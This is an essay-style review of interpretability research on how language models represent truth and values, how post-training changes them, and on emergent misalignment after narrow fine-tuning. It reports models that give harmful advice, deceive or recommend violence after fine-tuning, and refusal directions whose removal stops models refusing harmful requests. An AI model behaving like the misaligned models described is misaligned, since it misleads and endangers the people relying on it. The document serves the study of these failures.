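The case for convergence rests on the assumption that there is one reality behind all the observations. Texts mostly agree about where Paris is but disagree about abortion, so a model that attributed the same opinion on abortion to every author would predict those texts badly. Suppose 55 per cent of texts about a policy approve of it and 45 per cent condemn it. By the binary entropy formula that Ravfogel and colleagues used for truth, a model that ignores who is writing loses about 0.99 bits per verdict. A model that can infer the author's side from earlier text loses almost nothing. If 99 per cent of texts agree, knowing the author's side can reduce the loss by at most 0.08 bits. Keeping track of whose opinion it is therefore reduces training loss much more when people disagree.

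Models should therefore converge on who believes what, which is factual knowledge about people. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, found strong agreement of this kind. They told eight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters to respond as an American liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and measured the cosines between 33 directions, such as good–bad, soft–hard and liberal–conservative. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine between "liberal" and "good" was 0.39 for the liberal persona, −0.47 for the conservative one, and close to zero with no persona.

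For each of the 528 pairs of directions, the researchers subtracted the conservative cosine from the liberal one. These differences had an average correlation of 0.84 between models, so the models have converged on how liberals and conservatives disagree, though not on one side's views. The differences also had an average correlation of 0.64 with those between word vectors trained on liberal and on conservative texts, so the models probably learned much of the pattern from partisan writing.

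Contested facts behaved the same way. Kozlowski and colleagues trained separate truth and morality probes on uncontroversial examples with no persona, then applied them to controversial claims about topics like election fraud and gun ownership. Both kinds of probe gave politically slanted readings that depended on the persona. So whether people agree about a question may matter more than whether it concerns a fact or a value. Models could converge on the view that eating detergent is bad as readily as on the location of Paris, and some of the utility convergence Mazeika and colleagues found may reflect uncontroversial values like this. On abortion, a larger model might learn more exactly what each side thinks without moving towards either. The eight models come from four families with two sizes each, so comparing the sizes within each family would be a first test of this.

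## Does training after pretraining change values more than facts?

Post-training changes a model's behavior far more than its representation of truth. We don't know whether it changes moral representations more than factual ones, because nobody has tested moral and factual directions in the same way on the same models. An apparent effect of scale may come from post-training if a study compares a small base model with a large assistant, or if developers post-train their larger models more heavily.

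### Applying a base model's probe to its assistant

Post-training starts from the base model's parameters, so the assistant has the same width and its axes should be arranged similarly. A researcher can therefore fit a probe for a concept on the base model, freeze it, and apply it to the assistant's activations for the same texts. A second probe, fitted on the assistant, shows how much information about the concept can be recovered. If both probes are accurate, the direction has carried over, but if only the second is, the assistant still represents the concept differently from the base model.

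In the first section's worked example, the direction (4, 3) with a cut-off of 26.5 separated true statements from false ones. If post-training adds 3 to every x-coordinate, the false statement at (3, 1) moves to (6, 1) and scores 27, so the old probe classifies it as true. But every score rises by the same 12 points, so the same direction still separates the statements once the cut-off is raised to 38.5.

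Suppose instead that post-training rotates the plane by 90 degrees, which takes (x, y) to (−y, x). The true statements now score −1 and −3, and the false ones score −9 and 5. No cut-off separates these scores, but a new probe could still separate the statements perfectly. A drop in accuracy is therefore evidence of a changed direction only if adjusting the cut-off doesn't restore accuracy.

### Facts and truth carry over

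In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, comparing each base model with its finished assistant and with an intermediate version whose only training after pretraining was on example conversations.

They first looked at where the models store facts, using Marks and Tegmark's method of swapping activations between true and false statements. In Llama, the maps for the base model and the assistant correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. The method sets the weaker half of the effects to zero, so it could miss small differences. When they swapped activations between the two models, the base model's activations nearly always worked in the assistant, but the assistant's often failed in the base model. Post-training seems to have kept the old representations of facts and added some that the base model can't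 use.

The truth direction carried over almost completely, while the direction for refusing requests did not. The table shows the results for the Llama assistant, with the first two rows averaged over six datasets. A steering effect of 1 would mean complete certainty in the opposite answer.

| Test on the Llama 3.1 8B assistant | Assistant's own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on true and false statements | 92.7% | 93.2% |
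| Effect of steering between TRUE and FALSE | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Harmful requests refused after removing the refusal direction (98% before) | 1% | 95% |
| Harmless requests refused after adding the refusal direction (0% before) | 100% | 8% |

For some datasets, the base model's truth probe was more accurate on the assistant than on the base model. On city statements, its accuracy was 81.1 per cent on the base model and 95.9 per cent on the assistant. Post-training may have pushed true and false statements further apart along the same direction. But this probe has no adjustable cut-off, so a shift in all the activations could also have raised its accuracy.

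These were short, plain statements. Ying and colleagues found that post-training moved sycophantic lies away from other falsehoods, which suggests that less ordinary falsehoods may not carry over as well.

### Refusal is a rule of conduct

Du and colleagues found the refusal direction by taking the difference between mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I can't".

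Results from other models in the study are more mixed than the table, which makes the change look total. When the researchers added the base model's direction to the intermediate version of Llama, the model refused 85 per cent of harmless requests. In Qwen1.5 0.5B, removing the base model's direction cut the assistant's refusals of harmful requests from 85 to 13 per cent, which means much of the direction had carried over. In Gemma 2 9B, the same procedure cut them only from 98 to 87 per cent.

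The comparison with truth is also slightly unfair. In Llama, all the truth directions came from the same layer and the same position in the text, but the researchers took each refusal direction from whichever position worked best. That was the fourth-last token in the base model, the second-last in the intermediate version and the last in the assistant. This choice may account for some of the difference between the refusal directions.

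The two models' "refusal" directions may also represent different things. The base model refused only 21 per cent of harmful requests, so its direction may mostly represent that a request concerns something dangerous, while the assistant's may represent a decision to decline. A model could learn to decline without any change in what it represents as wrong. The result is therefore good evidence that post-training changes the mechanism behind a rule of conduct, but little evidence about moral concepts. The missing test is to take a moral probe from the same base model and apply it to the assistant.

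Du and colleagues also looked at confidence, which often differs between base models and assistants. In each model, they identified ten "entropy neurons," which make its predictions more or less certain without changing their order. At least eight of the ten were the same in every pair of models, so these neurons don't explain the difference in confidence.

### Moral judgements can improve without moral reorganisation

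Yu and colleagues conclude that moral structure emerges during pretraining and that post-training selectively changes it. But they computed new directions for each version of a model, so their results can't show whether the directions moved.

The best evidence comes from *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026), which trained the same models in two ways. It used 251,334 human judgements of everyday acts, each labelled with a moral category and a strength. One method was direct preference optimisation, a common form of post-training that raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. The other trained the model's activations, rather than its answers, so that acts people judge alike would have similar activations.

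Li and colleagues measured moral organisation by correlating, across pairs of acts, the similarity of a model's activations with the similarity of human judgements. The correlation started at about 0.05 in three Qwen3 models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Preference training quickly raised the accuracy of the models' moral judgements to between 0.69 and 0.78 but left the correlation almost unchanged. Training the activations raised the correlation to between 0.24 and 0.28 but improved the judgements only slightly.

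The two methods also had opposite effects on safety. Before training, 26.2 per cent of attempts to trick Qwen3-8B into harmful answers succeeded on one benchmark. This fell to 14.7 per cent after training on the activations and rose to 37.6 per cent after preference training. All four models showed the same pattern. So a model can learn to give the approved moral answer while becoming easier to misuse.

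But the correlation is a coarse measure. It averages over layers and depends on everything that makes two acts similar, including their topic. Preference training might have sharpened a single good–bad direction without changing the correlation much. The same problem affects the researchers' survey of 23 models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. The average activations for respecting authority and for subverting it were similar (a mean cosine of 0.65), but both kinds of act involve bosses, parents and police, and a narrower direction could still separate them. Base and post-trained versions generally had similar patterns across layers, and larger models still had the weaknesses.

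A small experiment on American constitutional law suggests the opposite. It tested models from 3 billion to about 30 billion parameters on 49 landmark Supreme Court cases. Claude Opus 4.5 scored how much each decision relied on five principles: free expression, equal protection, due process, federalism and privacy. Probes predicted these scores better than probes fitted to shuffled scores in most post-trained models, but not reliably in most base models. The Qwen models were exceptions, and model size had no clear effect.

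Base models may still have the concepts. The probes read the last token of a prompt that asked how the court should rule and which principles should guide it, so they may detect the answer an assistant is about to give. A base model may be about to continue the text differently. Probing both versions while they read the facts of the case would be a fairer test, ideally with more than 49 cases.

### Values the model has and values it is told to have

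*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes intrinsic values, which an assistant expresses without special instructions, from prompted values, which it expresses when told, for example, that it values excitement and novelty. The study uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include benevolence, power and universalism.

For each value, they collected the model's replies to real users' questions and used GPT-4o-mini to label which replies expressed it. They computed a value vector as the difference in mean activations between replies that expressed the value and replies that didn't. They did this once for replies generated without instructions and once for replies generated with them. They then identified "value neurons", units whose output points strongly into the plane that contains both vectors.

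In every layer, the intrinsic and prompted vectors for a value had a positive cosine similarity, and some neurons contributed to both. The part specific to the intrinsic vector made the vocabulary of replies more varied, while the part specific to the prompted vector made the model follow instructions more closely, even in translation and in attempts to bypass its safeguards. A vector extracted with a value prompt therefore mixes the value with instruction-following, and studies that find moral or "evil" directions by prompting may have the same problem.

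Han and colleagues studied only post-trained models, mainly with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so their term "intrinsic" covers everything learned in both pretraining and post-training. Extracting the same vectors from the base models would show what post-training adds.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a finished assistant on a small dataset gives researchers more control, because they know exactly what the model learned from. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a reply that contained insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it recommended violence as a way to make money quickly. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect didn't appear after training on secure code, or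 on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect and found that it also appears after fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so the fine-tuning must do more than erase safety training.

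### Does one "bad" direction explain it?

An attractive explanation is that models have a general good–bad direction and that any bad training data pushes them along it. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found support for this when they subtracted average activations to get a "misalignment direction" from each of several models trained on different kinds of bad advice. The cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8. In their 2025 work on persona vectors, Chen and colleagues compared a model's activations under an evil prompt and a kind prompt, and found that narrow fine-tuning moved models along the resulting direction.

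Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after fine-tuning. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Since the autoencoder had learned its features from pretraining text, the researchers suspect that fine-tuning activates a character the model already represents. But the autoencoder's features are fixed, so this method would miss any new ones that fine-tuning created.

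Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, also found shared components. They fine-tuned three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on medical, financial and sports advice. All three shared three influential attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of a layer. Restoring the original output of five heads in the finance version reduced misaligned answers from 50.7 to 12.5 per cent.

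All the training sets in that experiment contained advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the shared direction survives a change of format. They rewrote some datasets as code while keeping the content. Another of their datasets contained only unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

| Model | Training sets compared | Mean cosine |
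|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice, unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice, the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice, unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

Training on dangerous medical advice and training on odd taste in music gave nearly the same direction as long as both datasets were written as chats. Noisy estimates could have lowered some of the other cosines, but a steering test is also evidence against a single shared direction. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised them to 15.3 per cent.

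The researchers propose that the effect is ordinary generalisation. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test question's activation lay from the average activation for the training questions. The closer it was, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in which fine-tuning shifted activations in overlapping ways for training questions and unrelated ones.

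Li and colleagues also argue against the persona explanation because models given only an evil prompt showed almost no such correlation on average (−0.08). But the correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across four models, so the average is weak evidence.

Whether different model families share a direction is even less certain. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that directions mapped from one family to another reduced misbehaviour, but random directions of the same size worked about as well.

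If one axis controlled everything, a model's overall rate of misbehaviour would also predict each kind of misbehaviour. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested this with eight behaviours, eight models and 13 training sets. The usual eight-question score accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in the behaviours. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, 68 per cent differed substantially in at least one behaviour, most often deception. The behaviours seem to share a common component, but it leaves a lot unexplained, so the results fit the partly overlapping directions for different kinds of good better than a single axis.

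### Do the models lose facts as well?

Fine-tuning often makes models say more false things, but most of these models keep their abilities. Domingues and colleagues scored each behaviour by dividing the increase in its rate by the largest possible increase. A model whose rate rose from 20 to 60 per cent would score 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The capability column averages scores on tests of science questions, arithmetic problems and following instructions.

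| Model | All eight behaviours | Made-up facts | Deception | Capability, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.271 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.320 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.200 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.730 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.001 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.262 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
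| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.406 | 0.446 | −1.7 |

Llama 3.3 70B, for example, made up far more facts but lost less than 2 points of capability. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) similarly reports that honesty scores could fall by more than 20 per cent, with no loss of capability, when only 1 per cent of the training data was bad.

Untruthfulness and other misbehaviour don't always occur together. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned models on insecure code and compared them with versions trained on secure code. Fifteen training runs made a model worse on at least one of two tests: thirteen on common misconceptions, seven on broad misbehaviour, and five on both.

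These tests measure answers, so they can't show whether a misaligned model still represents the truth. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, come closest to testing that. They had Llama 3.3 70B either admit or hide mistakes it had supposedly made, and derived an honesty direction from the two sets of replies. Steering along the same direction restored honest answers in a model with emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how the model acted but left a usable distinction between honest and dishonest replies, at least partly along the original direction.

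Wang and colleagues reversed the effect with about 200 harmless examples, which seems to support the same view. But *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for caution. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice, and at first 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and this rapid reversal largely disappeared when the researchers matched their lengths. A sudden turn in the trained parameters, which earlier work had linked to misalignment, appeared only in the first round of training.

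Nobody seems to have trained a moral probe on the original model and then tested it on the misaligned version. If the probe still separated kind acts from cruel ones while the model recommended cruelty, the fine-tuning would have changed the model's behavior but not its representation of what is good.

### Are larger models more susceptible?

Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. When they trained models on insecure code, larger models tended to become more severely misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. Only two open models became misaligned in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. When they trained models on reckless medical advice, all 12 models they tested became misaligned and the correlation rose to 0.90.

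Domingues and colleagues' table shows no clear trend with size. Qwen3 32B changed slightly less than Qwen3 8B, and the two Gemma 3 models changed by the same amount. This is compatible with the correlation in the first study, because that correlation depends on its largest models and Domingues and colleagues tested none above 70 billion parameters. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8 27B may also come from the fine-tuning method, which did not update an important part of 48 of the model's 64 layers.

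Training length also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein found that in five of the seven runs where insecure code caused broad misbehaviour, they could have avoided the misbehaviour by stopping early, after the model had learned at least 90 per cent of the coding task. If a fixed training schedule takes large models further past that point than small ones, part of the size effect would reflect overtraining.

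Post-training may also affect how much a model's alignment deteriorates. Training on insecure code lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's alignment score by 3.74 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.82 for its base version, although both have 671 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models with better initial behaviour deteriorated more, even after accounting for size. Qwen3-30B doesn't fit this pattern, since its base version showed a significant effect in one of two runs and its assistant version in neither. Even so, in a study that included only assistants, an apparent effect of size could come from heavier post-training.
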